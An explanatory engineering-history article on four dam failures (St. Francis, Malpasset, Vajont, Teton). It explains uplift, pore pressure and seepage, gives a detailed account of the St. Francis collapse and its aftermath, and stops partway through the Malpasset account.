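# Lessons from the St. Francis, Malpasset, Vajont and Teton dam failures

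## How dams hold back water, and the four failures in brief

Floods from the reservoirs of four large dams, St. Francis in California (1928), Malpasset in southern France (1959), Vajont in northern Italy (1963) and Teton in Idaho (1976), killed nearly 3,000 people in total. Dam engineers still study them because each exposed a different way that a dam can fail to hold back water. All four disasters began in rock or soil: in the foundation at St. Francis, in a valley side at Malpasset, on a mountain above the lake at Vajont, and inside the dam at Teton.

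A dam is a barrier across a river valley, and the lake behind it is its reservoir. The water pressure on the upstream face equals the depth times the water's unit weight, or roughly 100 kilopascals (the weight of ten tonnes on a square metre) for every ten metres of depth. A deeper lake presses harder and over a taller face, so the total force grows with the square of the depth. A lake 60 metres deep pushes on each metre of a dam's length with a force of about 1,800 tonnes, which the dam must transfer to something that will not move.

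### Three kinds of dam

A gravity dam is a concrete or masonry wall that holds back water with its weight. The weight presses the dam onto the rock, so that friction and bond along the base keep it from sliding downstream. Its cross-section is roughly a triangle, upright on the lake side and sloping on the other. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Gravity Dam Design* (1995) gives the usual slope as 0.7 to 0.8 metres outward for each metre of height, which makes the base nearly as wide as the dam is tall. The designer must check that the dam will not slide, tip over its downstream edge, or overload the concrete or the rock. The Corps' rule against tipping in normal operation is that the combined force of water and weight must pass through the middle third of the base, which keeps the whole base pressed against the rock. St. Francis was a gravity dam, 62 metres high and 53 metres thick at the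 bottom. Although it was curved in plan, it relied on its weight to hold back the water.

Malpasset was about as high as St. Francis but only some 7 metres thick at the base. It could be so thin because it was an arch dam, which works like the arch of a bridge laid on its side. The dam curves upstream, so the water squeezes the concrete along the curve, and the two ends carry the thrust into the valley sides, or abutments. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Arch Dam Design* (1994) notes that a thin dam presses harder on the rock because it touches a smaller area, and that the abutments need to be as sound as the rock under the deepest part of the dam. Designers therefore look for narrow canyons with strong walls, and they aim the thrust well into the hillside, at more than about 30 degrees to the contour lines of the rock, so that enough rock lies downstream to resist it. Vajont was also an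 arch dam, and at 262 metres one of the tallest dams of any kind.

Teton was an earthfill dam, a broad bank of compacted soil. Soil is cheap and tolerates some settling, but water passes through it. Builders therefore usually give the dam a core of fine, low-permeability soil with coarser, more stable material on either side, and they often extend the core down into a trench cut in the foundation. Some water still gets through. A little leakage is mostly a nuisance in a concrete dam, but in an earthfill dam the moving water can carry away the soil the dam is made of.

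### The ground as part of the dam

André Coyne, the French engineer who designed Malpasset, used to tell his students in Paris that a dam has two parts, the artificial one and the natural one that surrounds and supports it. He said the natural part was more important and was "the one nobody notices". Duffaut and Larouzée (2019) quote the lecture in *Geology, Engineering and Humanities*, their study of how Malpasset failed.

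Most failures of concrete dams trace back to the foundation, according to *Foundation Risks for Concrete Dams* (2019), a manual from the Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that built many of the large dams of the American West, including Teton. The Bureau counts the abutments as part of the foundation. The usual failure of a concrete dam on rock is a slide along a plane of weakness that was there before the dam, such as a joint, a fault or a bed of shale. Most rock contains such planes, and two or three can meet and cut out a wedge. If the wedge has a free face downstream, it can move and take the part of the dam resting on it. The dangerous plane may reach the surface downstream of the dam, in ground that the builders never cleared or mapped. For arch dams, the Bureau's *Concrete Arch Dams* (2019) gives sliding on weak foundation planes as the primary cause of past failures.

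The ground upstream of a dam also matters. A slope that has stood for thousands of years may slide once a lake soaks its base, and the Corps now tells designers to check a reservoir's banks for possible landslides before choosing a site.

### What water pressure does to a surface

Rock and soil are full of gaps: pores between grains, joints, cracks, the thin crushed zones along faults. Water in those gaps is under pressure, and engineers call this the pore pressure. It matters because of the way friction works. Two surfaces resist sliding in proportion to the force that presses them together. If water under pressure fills the gap between them, the water carries part of the load and pushes the surfaces apart. Water offers no friction of its own, so the share of the load that it carries does nothing to prevent a slide. What remains is the effective stress:

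effective stress = total stress − pore pressure

The friction law then gives the strength of the surface, meaning the greatest sideways stress that it can resist:

strength = cohesion + effective stress × tan φ

Here φ is the angle of internal friction, and its tangent is the coefficient of friction. Cohesion is any glue-like bond across the surface. Engineers typically assume it is zero for a continuous crack in rock, because it is hard to estimate and greatly affects the result.

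Suppose a flat seam lies under 40 metres of rock, which presses on it with a total stress of about 1,000 kilopascals. The seam has a coefficient of friction of 0.6 and no cohesion, and a nearby dam pushes the rock sideways, so the seam has to resist a stress of 300 kilopascals. If the pore pressure in the seam is 200 kilopascals, the effective stress is 800, and friction can supply 0.6 × 800 = 480, well above the 300 required. If water from the reservoir then seeps into the seam and raises the pore pressure to 500 kilopascals, about the water pressure at a depth of 50 metres, the effective stress falls to 500. Friction can then supply exactly 300, and any further rise in pore pressure will set the rock moving. The weight of the rock and the push of the dam have not changed, and there may be no sign at the surface that the pore pressure has risen.

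Engineers express the margin as a factor of safety, which is the available resistance divided by the load. They expect failure when this factor is below 1. In the example, it drops from 1.6 (480/300) to 1.0. The US Army Corps of Engineers asks for a factor of safety against sliding of at least 2.0 for gravity dams in normal operation, 1.7 under unusual loads such as a large flood, and 1.3 under extreme loads such as the strongest credible earthquake.

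Those minimums assume a thorough investigation of the site. An engineer can calculate a factor of safety only for a surface that somebody has found or thought of, and even then the strength used in the calculation may be wrong. The Bureau of Reclamation describes tests in which researchers sheared a large piece of naturally fractured rock, then cut it into smaller and smaller specimens and sheared those. On average, the strength increased as the specimens got smaller, so a laboratory-sized sample can make a hillside look stronger than it is.

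### Uplift

Uplift is the upward force that pore pressure exerts on the base of a dam or the underside of a block of rock, offsetting some of its weight. For a gravity dam without drains, the Corps has designers assume that the pressure under the base falls in a straight line from the full pressure of the lake at the upstream edge to the pressure of any water standing at the downstream edge.

Concrete weighs about 2.4 times as much as water. In a plain triangular dam with the lake up to its crest and no water on the downstream side, straight-line uplift therefore cancels 1/2.4 of the weight, or about 42 percent, however wide the base. If the base is 0.8 times the height, the dam needs a coefficient of friction of about 0.89 to stay put by friction alone, but a designer who ignores uplift would calculate only about 0.52 and think the dam much safer than it is.

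### Seepage, grout, drains and filters

Seepage is water that flows slowly through the ground or a dam. By Darcy's law, the flow is proportional to the permeability of the material and to the hydraulic gradient, which is the drop in water level divided by the length of the water's path. Engineers can therefore reduce seepage by making the ground less permeable or the path longer.

Grouting aims at both. Workers drill a row of holes into the rock and pump in cement, which spreads into the cracks and sets to form a grout curtain. Because the grout only reaches cracks it can flow into, the curtain is more a patchy zone than a sheet. Arthur Casagrande, a founder of soil mechanics who later served on the panel that investigated Teton, showed that even a small percentage of open space in such a barrier removes most of its effect. The Bureau advises anyone relying on a curtain to lower the water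 pressure to measure whether it has.

Drains are open holes in the rock, usually just downstream of the curtain, that let water escape before it builds up pressure under the dam. They may increase leakage, but they protect against sliding better than the curtain does because they relieve the pressure that causes the harm. Even rock that hardly leaks needs drains, since pressure can build up in it over time. According to *Risk Analysis for Concrete Gravity Structures* (2019), a line of working drains lowers the water pressure on a possible sliding surface, which raises the effective stress and the friction. The Corps ordinarily lets designers assume that drains remove a quarter to a half of the excess pressure. Drains must be deep enough to reach the water. At Hoover Dam, the first measurements showed less pressure relief than at other large dams, and the pressure fell after crews drilled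 deeper holes. Drains also clog, so crews have to keep cleaning them.

The main worry in an earthfill dam is that seepage may carry soil away. Water that leaves the soil through an open crack or a coarse layer can take particles with it. More water then flows through the gap and removes more particles, and a pipe may grow upstream through the dam until its roof collapses. This process is called internal erosion, or piping. Engineers guard against it with a filter, a layer of sand or gravel fine enough to hold the soil back and coarse enough to let the water through. Seepage cannot be stopped, according to the *Engineering Guidelines* (2020) of FERC, the federal regulator of hydropower dams in the United States, so safety depends on leaving it no unfiltered way out. Internal erosion can start without a flood or earthquake. FERC's *Internal Erosion* (2010) notes that it may therefore pose a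 higher risk to a dam than those rarer events.

The first filling of a reservoir tests all of this. Until the lake rises, the joints in the abutments have never held water at such pressure, and a hidden fault has never carried its full load. Pore pressure may also keep rising after the lake stops, as water seeps into tight rock. All four disasters happened during the first filling or soon after. St. Francis had been full for only days or weeks. Malpasset, finished five years earlier, filled for the first time on the day it broke. At Teton the water was still a metre below the spillway, and at Vajont the operators were lowering the lake from its highest level yet.

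### The four failures

Sources differ on the death tolls. For St. Francis, the case study *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)* gives roughly 425, while the Bureau of Reclamation cites an estimate of 470 and says nobody will ever know the exact number. For Malpasset, *Malpasset Dam (France, 1959)* gives 421, Duffaut and Larouzée give 423 and many missing, and the University of the West of England's *Case History 12* gives 424. *Vajont Dam (Italy, 1963)* estimates that more than 2,056 people died at Vajont. For Teton, *Failure of Teton Dam* (1976), by the Independent Panel to Review Cause of Teton Dam Failure, gives 14 deaths, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Teton Dam History* gives 11.

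| Dam | Date | Country | Type and height | Water released | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Francis | 12 March 1928 | United States | Gravity, 62 m | 47 million m³ | About 425 to 470 | Weak rock slid in the left abutment |
| Malpasset | 2 December 1959 | France | Arch, 66 m | About 50 million m³ | 421 to 424, perhaps more | Water pressure dislodged a wedge of rock in the left abutment |
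| Vajont | 9 October 1963 | Italy | Arch, 262 m | About 25 million m³, over the crest | 2,056 or more | A landslide threw the lake over a dam that held |
| Teton | 5 June 1976 | United States | Earthfill, 93 m above the riverbed | A lake 82 m deep at the dam, in under six hours | 11 or 14 | Internal erosion of the core |

The volume of water explains little of the difference in deaths. Vajont sent about half as much water down its valley as St. Francis or Malpasset and killed more than four times as many people as either. The flood reached the town of Longarone at 10:43 p.m., about four minutes after the slide, and killed 94 percent of the people there. St. Francis and Malpasset also failed after dark. Teton broke just before noon, hours after workers had seen muddy water coming out of it. Its outflow peaked at about 28,000 cubic metres a second, but the Independent Panel to Review Cause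 of Teton Dam Failure believed that people downstream received warnings in time.

What did engineers learn from these four failures about water, rock and soil? And which features of dams, and of the failures, made it possible to learn this?

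## St. Francis, 1928: foundation geology and uplift

William Mulholland, the chief water engineer of Los Angeles, built St. Francis Dam between 1924 and 1926 in San Francisquito Canyon, about 35 miles north-west of the city centre. He had started out as a ditch tender, taught himself engineering, and become famous for the aqueduct he finished in 1913, which brought water to Los Angeles from the Owens Valley, more than 200 miles away. The aqueduct crossed the San Andreas fault, and Mulholland wanted to keep a year's supply of water on the city's side of the fault in case an earthquake cut the aqueduct. Los Angeles was growing by about 100,000 people a year, so the planned size of the dam increased as the city needed more water.

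### The site

The canyon looked ideal for a dam because it narrowed just below a broad, flat valley. With about 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, Mulholland could hold back 47 million cubic metres of water, while the dam's near twin above Hollywood, about as high, held only 9 million. In *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure and Its Impact*, the geological engineer J. David Rogers explains that landslides from the east side blocked the canyon thousands of years ago and formed a lake, which slowly filled with sediment and became the flat valley. The creek then cut a new channel at the foot of the slide. The left side of Mulholland's dam rested against the landslide.

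The rock on the left side was mica schist, which splits into thin sheets. The sheets sloped down towards the canyon at about 35 degrees, roughly parallel to the hillside, so slabs could slide off easily. The mica between them was slippery and kept water from draining across the layers. On the upper two-thirds of the right side, the rock was weak sandstone and conglomerate containing gypsum. Lawyers suing the city later demonstrated that a piece of it would fall apart in a glass of water. A fault separated the two kinds of rock and ran under the right side of the dam.

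Mulholland knew that the schist was poor. A decade earlier he had run the aqueduct through this canyon in a tunnel because he thought the schist too slippery to carry a channel along the hillside, and his tunnellers had called it "heavy ground". He seems to have worried less about the sandstone. To test whether it held water, his men dug pits in it, filled them and watched the level. The level fell little, but Rogers thinks this was because the wet walls crumbled into the pits and replaced the water that had soaked away.

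Accounts of the drilling differ. According to *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)*, the crews drilled four or five holes, all on the west side and none deeper than 5 metres. Rogers, in *Who Designed the Ill-Fated St. Francis Dam?*, found city records of ten holes, all in the creek bed and 4 to 8 metres deep. In both accounts, no one drilled into the schist slope on the left. Workers dug a tunnel about 9 metres long there, partly by blasting, and kept it open until construction began. The city's engineers told the coroner's jury that they had stored the rock cores in a tunnel on that side, and that the landslide had carried them away.

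### A borrowed design, raised twice

Nobody designed St. Francis Dam for its site. Rogers read the 847-page transcript of the inquest, in which several engineers each testified that someone else had designed the dam. The only calculations were for the Hollywood dam, which stood on sandstone. W. W. Hurlbut, who ran the design office, testified that his staff had made no changes to fit the different conditions. They kept the Hollywood coefficient of friction, two-thirds, although Edgar Bayley, who had done the Hollywood calculations, guessed on the witness stand that the true figure at St. Francis was between 0.25 and 0.30. Rogers estimates that it was between 0.36 and 0.58.

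The city then raised the dam's planned height by 3 metres in July 1924, just before the first concrete was poured, and by another 3 metres a year later, after eleven months of pouring. Each new reservoir capacity matched the city's water consumption for the previous year. The city did not thicken the base to match the added height. The usual figure of 53 metres for the base thickness comes from a drawing that the city gave investigators after the failure. Rogers compared the drawing with construction photographs and the surviving concrete, and concluded that the base was at most about 45 metres thick, for a dam 62 metres high.

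The dam had little to control the water beneath it. It had no grout curtain, and its cutoff trench was only about a metre deep and a metre wide. The ten exploratory holes in the creek bed became relief wells, a kind of drain. There were none under the sloping sides, so only the central 37 metres of the roughly 200-metre-long dam were protected.

### What uplift does to the overturning calculation

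A gravity dam that tips over rotates about its toe, the downstream edge of its base. The upstream edge is the heel. Suppose the dam's cross-section is a triangle with a vertical upstream face, height h and base width bh, and the lake reaches the crest. Let w be the weight of a cubic metre of water and s the density of the concrete divided by that of water. The forces below are per metre of the dam's length.

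The lake pushes with a force of wh²/2, centred a third of the way up. Its turning effect about the toe, the force times its distance, is therefore wh³/6. The concrete weighs swbh²/2, and its centre of gravity lies two-thirds of the base width from the toe, so its weight holds the dam down with a turning effect of swb²h³/3. Dividing the second by the first gives

factor of safety without uplift = 2sb²

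Now add straight-line uplift, with full lake pressure at the heel and none at the toe. Its force is wbh²/2, and it too acts two-thirds of the base width from the toe. It adds wb²h³/3 to the turning effect of the lake, and the factor becomes

factor of safety with uplift = 2sb² / (1 + 2b²)

The height cancels out, so the result depends only on the dam's shape and the density of its concrete. The concrete at St. Francis was light, about 2.26 times as dense as water. For a base 0.7 times the height, the factor is about 2.2 without uplift and 1.1 with it.

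Bayley's testimony shows how a careful engineer could overlook uplift. His rule of thumb was to make the base at least as wide as the height divided by the square root of s, the specific gravity of the concrete. The rule is sound for a triangular dam without uplift. At the minimum width, the combined force of water and weight passes through the edge of the middle third of the base, and the factor of safety against overturning is exactly 2, which is the factor Bayley reported for Hollywood. With concrete of this density, the rule requires a base 0.67 times the height. If uplift is present, the middle-third condition instead requires a base equal to the height divided by the square root of s − 1, or 0.89 times the height.

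A factor of 1.1 also leaves less margin than it appears to, because the heel tends to lift when the combined force falls outside the middle third of the base. Lake water then enters the crack at full pressure, which increases the uplift and can lengthen the crack. In the triangular dam, a crack extending just over a quarter of the way under the base reduces the factor to 1.

Rogers and McMahon, in *Reassessment of the St. Francis Dam Failure*, made the calculation for the real dam in 1993. Assuming full uplift, they got safety factors just under 1 for much of the dam, even though their profile was slightly thicker than the dam the city had built. Mulholland had told the inquest that the factor was three or four. Full uplift is a pessimistic assumption for the centre, where the relief wells may have been working, but a fair one for the sides.

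By this calculation, the dam should have tipped over as soon as the reservoir filled. Rogers and McMahon think that its curve kept it standing for a time. The designers had left the curve out of their calculations, which seemed cautious. When the dam's weight alone was not enough to resist the water, it began to act partly as an arch and pushed sideways into the valley walls. The pressure was greatest near the top, where it reached nearly 500 kilopascals with the lake close to full. On the left, the dam pushed into schist that was prone to sliding along its layers. The dam first relied on this arch action when the lake rose to within about 1.5 metres of the spillway, and the lake stood above that level for the five weeks before the failure.

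### The collapse

The reservoir nearly filled in May 1927, then fell over the summer. Four cracks had opened across the dam as the concrete cooled and shrank. In January and February 1928, workers sealed the cracks on the downstream face with oakum, a tarred fibre used to caulk ships, and pumped grout in behind it. Rogers argues in his 2017 study of the inquest that this repair probably triggered the failure by trapping water under pressure inside the dam. The timing fits, but he doesn't calculate how much pressure built up, and the dam had enough other weaknesses to fail without that pressure.

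By 7 March the lake was within 10 centimetres of the spillway. On the morning of 12 March the damkeeper, Tony Harnischfeger, reported dirty water running down the right side, a possible sign of internal erosion. Mulholland and his deputy, Harvey Van Norman, drove out and found that the water came out of the ground clear and picked up mud from loose fill beside a road. They also saw a small, clear stream where the dam met the schist on the left. After about two hours they told Harnischfeger that the dam was safe and left, less than twelve hours before it broke. The clear water was good evidence against internal erosion, but they could not judge uplift from it.

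The fullest account of what happened next, outlined below, is Rogers's *Reassessment of the St. Francis Dam Failure* (1992). He later revised some of its details.

1. Water pressure built up in the schist under the left side. Rogers mapped the fractures still visible on the slope and found that they cut out wedges of rock beneath the steepest part of the dam's base. Two-thirds of the full lake pressure would have been enough to lift the worst-placed wedge with the dam on top of it, much as happened at Malpasset in 1959.
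2. For about 40 minutes before the collapse, a gauge fixed to the centre of the dam recorded what looked like a falling lake. A real fall of that size would have sent a torrent down the canyon, reaching more than 400 cubic metres a second, and people driving past saw nothing of the kind. More probably the dam was tilting and carrying the gauge up with it.
3. The lowest part of the left side broke out, and water shot through the hole and cut into the foot of the slope.
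4. At 11:57 and a half, about 400,000 cubic metres of schist came down. The slide cut a power line 27 metres above the crest, threw a wave up the far shore of the lake and pushed the left end of the dam across the front of its centre.
5. The debris blocked the gap for perhaps a minute before the lake tore through it. Rogers estimates the peak flow at 48,000 cubic metres a second.
6. The current dug a deep hole under the left half of the centre, which leaned towards it. That took away the support of the right side, and the right side gave way after the lake had already dropped by 15 metres or more.
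7. When the lake was almost empty, the undermined half of the centre toppled backwards into the hole. One block was left standing.

About five minutes after the slide, a wave roughly 34 metres high reached a power station 2.2 kilometres downstream and killed nearly everyone who lived there. Survivors described it as liquid mud. The water contained so much schist that it was dense enough to carry pieces of concrete weighing up to 10,000 tons for hundreds of metres. The reservoir emptied in under an hour, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2021). The flood reached the Pacific at about 5:30 a.m.

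### West or east?

Most people first heard a different account of the failure. Governor C. C. Young appointed a commission of four engineers and two geologists, who first met a week after the disaster. In his foreword to the *Report of the Commission Appointed by Governor C. C. Young*, Young explained that he wanted investigators with no connection to the planning or building of the dam. They visited the site once and finished on the sixth day, dating their letter to Young 24 March (California governor's commission, 1928).

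The commission thought the failure had begun on the right, where water had washed out the soft material along the fault. It thought the flood through that gap had then swirled against the opposite slope, undercut it and brought down the schist. This was a reasonable guess at the time, because the leaks that had alarmed Harnischfeger were on the right, the sandstone visibly dissolved, and the commission had identified pieces of the right side farther downstream than any from the left. But a whole section from low on the left was still missing. When the city's surveyors spent three months matching the scattered blocks to their places in the dam, they traced the most distant ones they could identify to that section.

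Rogers and McMahon warn against inferring much from the positions of the blocks, some of which nobody ever identified. There is stronger evidence that the left side failed first. The severed power line ran high on the left slope, and the last person to drive past, a few minutes before the line went down, had noticed nothing wrong with the dam. That left hardly any time for the right side to fail and an eddy to then erode the left slope from the bottom. The flood had twisted the gauge's pipe towards the left while the lake was still high. On the right, brush and loose road fill survived at levels that the water would have scoured if that side had opened with the lake full.

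A family who drove past the dam that evening said decades later that the road above its left end had dropped by about 30 centimetres, which would mean that the slope was already moving. This testimony is weaker than Rogers acknowledges, because at least three people used the same road later that night and reported nothing unusual. However, the argument that the failure began on the left side does not depend on it.

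Invention & Technology's *Why Did The Dam Burst?* called Rogers's theory "revolutionary and controversial". The historians Norris Hundley and Donald C. Jackson disagree with Rogers about Mulholland, but they have since supported his view that the dam first broke low on the left side. The exact trigger is much less certain. Rogers analysed seven ways the dam might have failed and found that it would have failed in every one.

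The commission had reasons to hurry. People suspected sabotage because angry Owens Valley ranchers had been dynamiting the aqueduct, and according to SCVHistory, a local history archive, the need to end these rumours contributed to the commission's errors. Congress was also debating what became Hoover Dam, another huge concrete dam. In his foreword, Young wrote that the great lesson of the disaster was that dams are entirely safe if they have suitable foundations and correct designs. A committee for the city council, led by Elwood Mead, the head of the Bureau of Reclamation, which was to build Hoover Dam, went further. It found the type and dimensions of the dam "amply sufficient" for a suitable foundation, according to the Los Angeles Evening Herald's *Dr. Mead Blames Base for L.A. Dam Disaster*.

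All the inquiries agreed that the foundation was bad, but the overturning calculation indicates that the dam was also too thin. Both groups had relied on the city's drawing, which showed a thicker base than the dam had. Haste and the inaccurate drawing are enough to explain these mistakes. It is harder to show whether the politics of Hoover Dam also influenced the findings. The mistakes lasted partly because the commission reported first and engineers kept quoting it. For decades, geology teachers took students to the site to show them the folly of building across a fault, and as far as Rogers could tell, nobody mentioned the landslide on the other side.

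### What Mulholland could have known

Hundley and Jackson hold Mulholland responsible by the standards of his own day. Their book *Heavy Ground* (2015) compares the dam with the engineering practice of the 1920s, according to Huntington Frontiers' *Lessons Learned*. Much of the evidence was already in print. In 1911, a concrete dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, had failed because of uplift and killed 78 people. In 1923, the year the city drew up its plans, the dam engineer Charles Paul published a textbook chapter on foundations. He wanted any masonry or concrete dam over 200 feet high to stand on firm rock without open seams or faults. He also wanted a geologist's report, cores at least 20 feet deep, grouting and cutoff trenches up both abutments. He wrote that engineers still argued about how to calculate uplift but all agreed that they must not ignore it.

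Rogers replies that they did not all agree. He looked up the four books that the city's engineers said they had consulted. One, from 1908, suggested that designers could neglect uplift. Two others recommended allowing for about two-thirds of the theoretical pressure. The fourth, Edward Wegmann's standard work on dams, held that nobody could estimate uplift accurately and left it to the engineer's judgment. Many designers believed that solid concrete on tight rock would stay practically dry, and the profession did not settle the matter until the early 1950s. Julian Hinds, who had joined Mulholland's bureau in January 1928, published the first thorough measurements of uplift under American dams that March, the month of the disaster.

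This is a good answer to the charge that Mulholland ignored settled science, but it does little to justify the dam's design. Bayley had based his calculations on one of the two books that recommended allowing for two-thirds of full uplift, by Charles Morrison and Orrin Brodie. With that allowance, the safety factor for the triangular dam falls from 2.2 to about 1.3. Morrison and Brodie let designers omit uplift if the dam had relief wells, but the city put wells only under the centre, so by their rule the design still had to allow for uplift under the sides.

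A proper geological study might not have found the ancient landslide, though *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)* suggests that it probably would have. Four prominent geologists saw the site, three of them after the collapse had exposed it, and only Bailey Willis, a retired Stanford professor, recognised the slide. Rogers walked the canyon for years but did not see it until he read Willis's 1928 article. Engineers around the world have unknowingly built at least 254 large and small dams against old landslides. A geologist would more likely have reported what Mulholland already knew, that the schist was slippery and split easily, and asked what the city planned to do about it.

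An outside engineer could have asked the same question. Mulholland had submitted his aqueduct to a board of consultants in 1906, but he did not submit St. Francis to anyone, perhaps because the fights over water had made his bureau secretive. The law did not require him to. Since 1917 California had required the builders of many dams to send their plans to the state engineer, but it exempted cities with their own engineering departments. At the inquest Mulholland took responsibility and asked the jury not to blame anyone else.

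### What changed

The St. Francis dam stood on two kinds of rock that met at a fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Responsibility for St. Francis Dam Disaster Placed With Water Board* (1928) reported that the coroner's jury, which included several engineers and builders, returned a verdict of engineering error. The jury recommended that a great dam "should never be left to the sole judgment of one man", however eminent, without independent experts to check it. The governor's commission also asked for outside review.

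California's legislature agreed, and in August 1929 it gave the state engineer authority over every non-federal dam more than 25 feet high or holding more than 50 acre-feet (about 62,000 cubic metres), including city-owned dams. His staff inspected 827 dams in a little over two years. They judged about a third of them safe, wanted to examine another third further, and found that the rest needed repairs or changes, often larger spillways.

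The state soon used its new powers to stop a dam that Los Angeles County was building at the Forks in San Gabriel Canyon. It would have been the largest in the world. Blasting had shattered the right abutment, and in September 1929 more than 150,000 cubic metres of it slid into the canyon. A state panel that included three geologists concluded that the county could not build the dam without endangering life and property, and the state cancelled the permit that November. The county later built a rockfill dam in the canyon instead.

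The Hollywood dam shows why the choice of reviewers mattered. It had the same design as St. Francis and stood above a crowded district. Several early reviews approved it, but residents kept demanding a panel free of the city's influence. The state convened a panel in 1930 that was much more critical, and a further review found the base too thin to withstand uplift. The city permanently lowered the lake, and in 1934 it quietly piled about 230,000 cubic metres of earth against the downstream face.

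A second law of August 1929 required civil engineers in California to register with the state, normally after six years of practice and a written examination. Mulholland became registered engineer number 2779. The campaign for registration had begun before the disaster. The legislature passed a similar bill in 1925, but the governor did not sign it, and two days before the dam broke, supporters formed an association to try again. Public anger over the disaster then got the new bill passed despite opposition from mining and mechanical engineers.

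The federal Bureau of Reclamation ordered all its dams examined three days after the collapse. Congress delayed Hoover Dam until a board of engineers and geologists had reviewed the plans. The board moved the dam to a canyon with better rock and asked the designers to reduce the pressure on the foundation by a quarter. American dam projects employed almost no geologists in the 1920s, according to Rogers, but by the 1930s employing them was normal.

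Designers were slower to account for uplift. They began to allow for it more regularly after 1928, but they argued about its size for another two decades, and drains under steep abutments did not become standard until engineers had worked out why Malpasset failed. Los Angeles no longer wanted a concrete dam, so it replaced St. Francis with an earthfill dam in nearby Bouquet Canyon and invited many outside experts to review it. Ralph Proctor, a field engineer who had also worked on St. Francis, devised a compaction test to prove that the soil was dense enough, and engineers still use it around the world.

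Some accounts also credit the disaster with hastening the creation of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), through which dam engineers of different countries exchange experience. *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)* states more cautiously that the failure added urgency to French efforts already under way. The dates support little more than that. According to the USSD, the American society of dam engineers, a French scientific congress at Grenoble called for a permanent international committee on large dams in 1925, and the World Power Conference backed the idea at Basel in 1926. UIA's *International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD)* also traces the body to those two meetings and dates its founding in Paris to 7 July 1928, less than four months after the flood. The plan was almost three years old by then, though St. Francis may have made the delegates more willing to sign.

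## Malpasset, 1959: water pressure in the rock of an abutment

André Coyne, who designed Malpasset, was president of ICOLD from 1946 to 1952. He had built his first large arch dam at Marèges in central France in the 1930s, and his arch dam at Tignes in the Alps was the tallest in Europe when he finished it in 1952. In 1956 he pointed out at a symposium that no arch dam had ever failed, although every other type had. Malpasset had been standing for two years by then, and its reservoir was far from full.

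### A site approved by letter

The Var, the department around Fréjus on the Mediterranean coast, wanted to store winter rain for its farms and growing resorts. The river Reyran is almost dry in summer and floods in autumn. Twelve kilometres above Fréjus, it cuts a gorge through gneiss, a hard banded rock. In 1946 the department asked Georges Corroy, a geology professor in Marseille, to study the site. Corroy knew the region well but had no experience of dams. He concentrated on whether the reservoir would leak, and judged the gorge suitable for a gravity dam at its upstream end.

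Cost then influenced the choice of scheme. The state corps of roads and bridges, the Ponts et Chaussées, proposed several dams at a cost of 2,500 million francs. The Génie Rural, the agriculture ministry's engineering service, wanted one large dam for 644 million, and the ministry offered to pay about 60 percent. The department chose the cheaper scheme in May 1951, according to Boudou (2015), in *Monographie de la rupture du barrage de Malpasset, 2 décembre 1959*.

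By then Coyne's firm had moved the site 200 metres downstream, where the gorge suited an arch dam. The firm consulted Corroy only by post, asking in a 1950 letter whether he objected to moving or raising the dam and whether a higher lake might leak. Corroy opposed the raising, accepted the move, and saw no need for another study. Boudou adds that Corroy still expected a gravity dam. If so, he had approved the site without considering the sideways thrust of an arch.

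Corroy had asked for more investigation because the gneiss varied from massive to crushed within short distances. The department set aside 27 million francs for geological surveys, but the engineers spent 8 million, and nobody dug the exploratory tunnels that Corroy had recommended in 1949. Inflation was about 10 percent a year, and Jean Goguel, the geologist who examined the site after the disaster, supposed that the engineers had hurried to start building before their budget lost value. Builders usually dig a tunnel to carry a river around the construction site, but the Reyran was so often dry that the builders at Malpasset left a gap in the dam instead. A tunnel on the appropriate bank would have crossed one of the faults that caused the failure, according to BARPI's *Burst of a dam* (2009), an accident report by the French environment ministry.

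Better surveys might not have saved the dam. Pierre Duffaut (2009), in *Cinquantenaire de la rupture des fondations et du barrage de Malpasset (Var)*, thinks that the boreholes of the time would probably have missed the fault that led to the failure, and that engineers who found it would have thought it harmless because it sloped upstream. He is probably right about boreholes, which each sample a column of rock only a few centimetres wide. A tunnel would at least have shown how badly broken the rock of the left bank was. Even without a tunnel, geological reports written during the excavation in 1952 recorded many faults and some clay, but the builders dug deeper in places and continued construction.

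At the trial, Corroy explained that he had trusted Coyne, who he thought had the soul of a geologist, and had gradually withdrawn from the project. The St. Francis jury had warned against leaving a great dam to one man's judgment, however eminent, but French law still allowed this at Malpasset, as California's had in 1928. A commission of specialists reviewed hydroelectric dams in France, but not Malpasset, which was an irrigation dam.

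### A thin arch without drains

The dam was 222 metres long at the crest, 6.9 metres thick at the base and 1.5 metres thick at the top. Coyne's firm had recently built a 57-metre-high dam at La Palisse with a thinner base, 5.7 metres, although newspapers later called Malpasset the thinnest dam in the world. At the top of the left bank the hillside fell away, so Coyne ended the arch against a thrust block, a mass of concrete about 20 metres long that was supposed to hold the end of the arch by its weight.

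The rock under the dam had no drains and no piezometers, the instruments that measure water pressure in the ground. This was normal for an arch dam. Bernard Goguel (2022), in *Malpasset presentation to ICOLD visitors 2022, May 31*, notes that Coyne understood uplift well in gravity dams and had strengthened some of them with steel cables anchored in the rock. He did not consider it in arch dams. Engineers reasoned that because the base of an arch is narrow, water had little area to push on. That is correct for the joint between concrete and rock, but deeper in the rock, water can press on surfaces many times larger.

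### Five years of filling

The reservoir began to fill in 1954. The owner of a fluorspar mine upstream went to court because the lake would flood the mine's tunnels and access road, and for some time the dam's managers released water to keep the lake about 13 metres below its normal level. Dry years slowed the filling further. The department provisionally accepted the dam in 1955 and 1956, although it had not yet carried its full load. Coyne's firm had no contract to monitor it afterwards.

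Surveyors were supposed to measure the positions of targets on the downstream face every year. Coyne's firm pressed for a baseline survey before filling, but nobody carried it out. Nobody made the 1957 survey either, apparently for lack of money. When the readings began, the water was already 34 to 40 metres deep, depending on the account, out of an eventual 64. Because the valley widens upwards, the thrust on the whole dam grows roughly with the cube of the depth, so at the first survey it had reached only 15 to 24 percent of its final value. Larouzée and Duffaut (2021), in *La rupture du barrage de Malpasset (France, 1959)*, give the higher figure.

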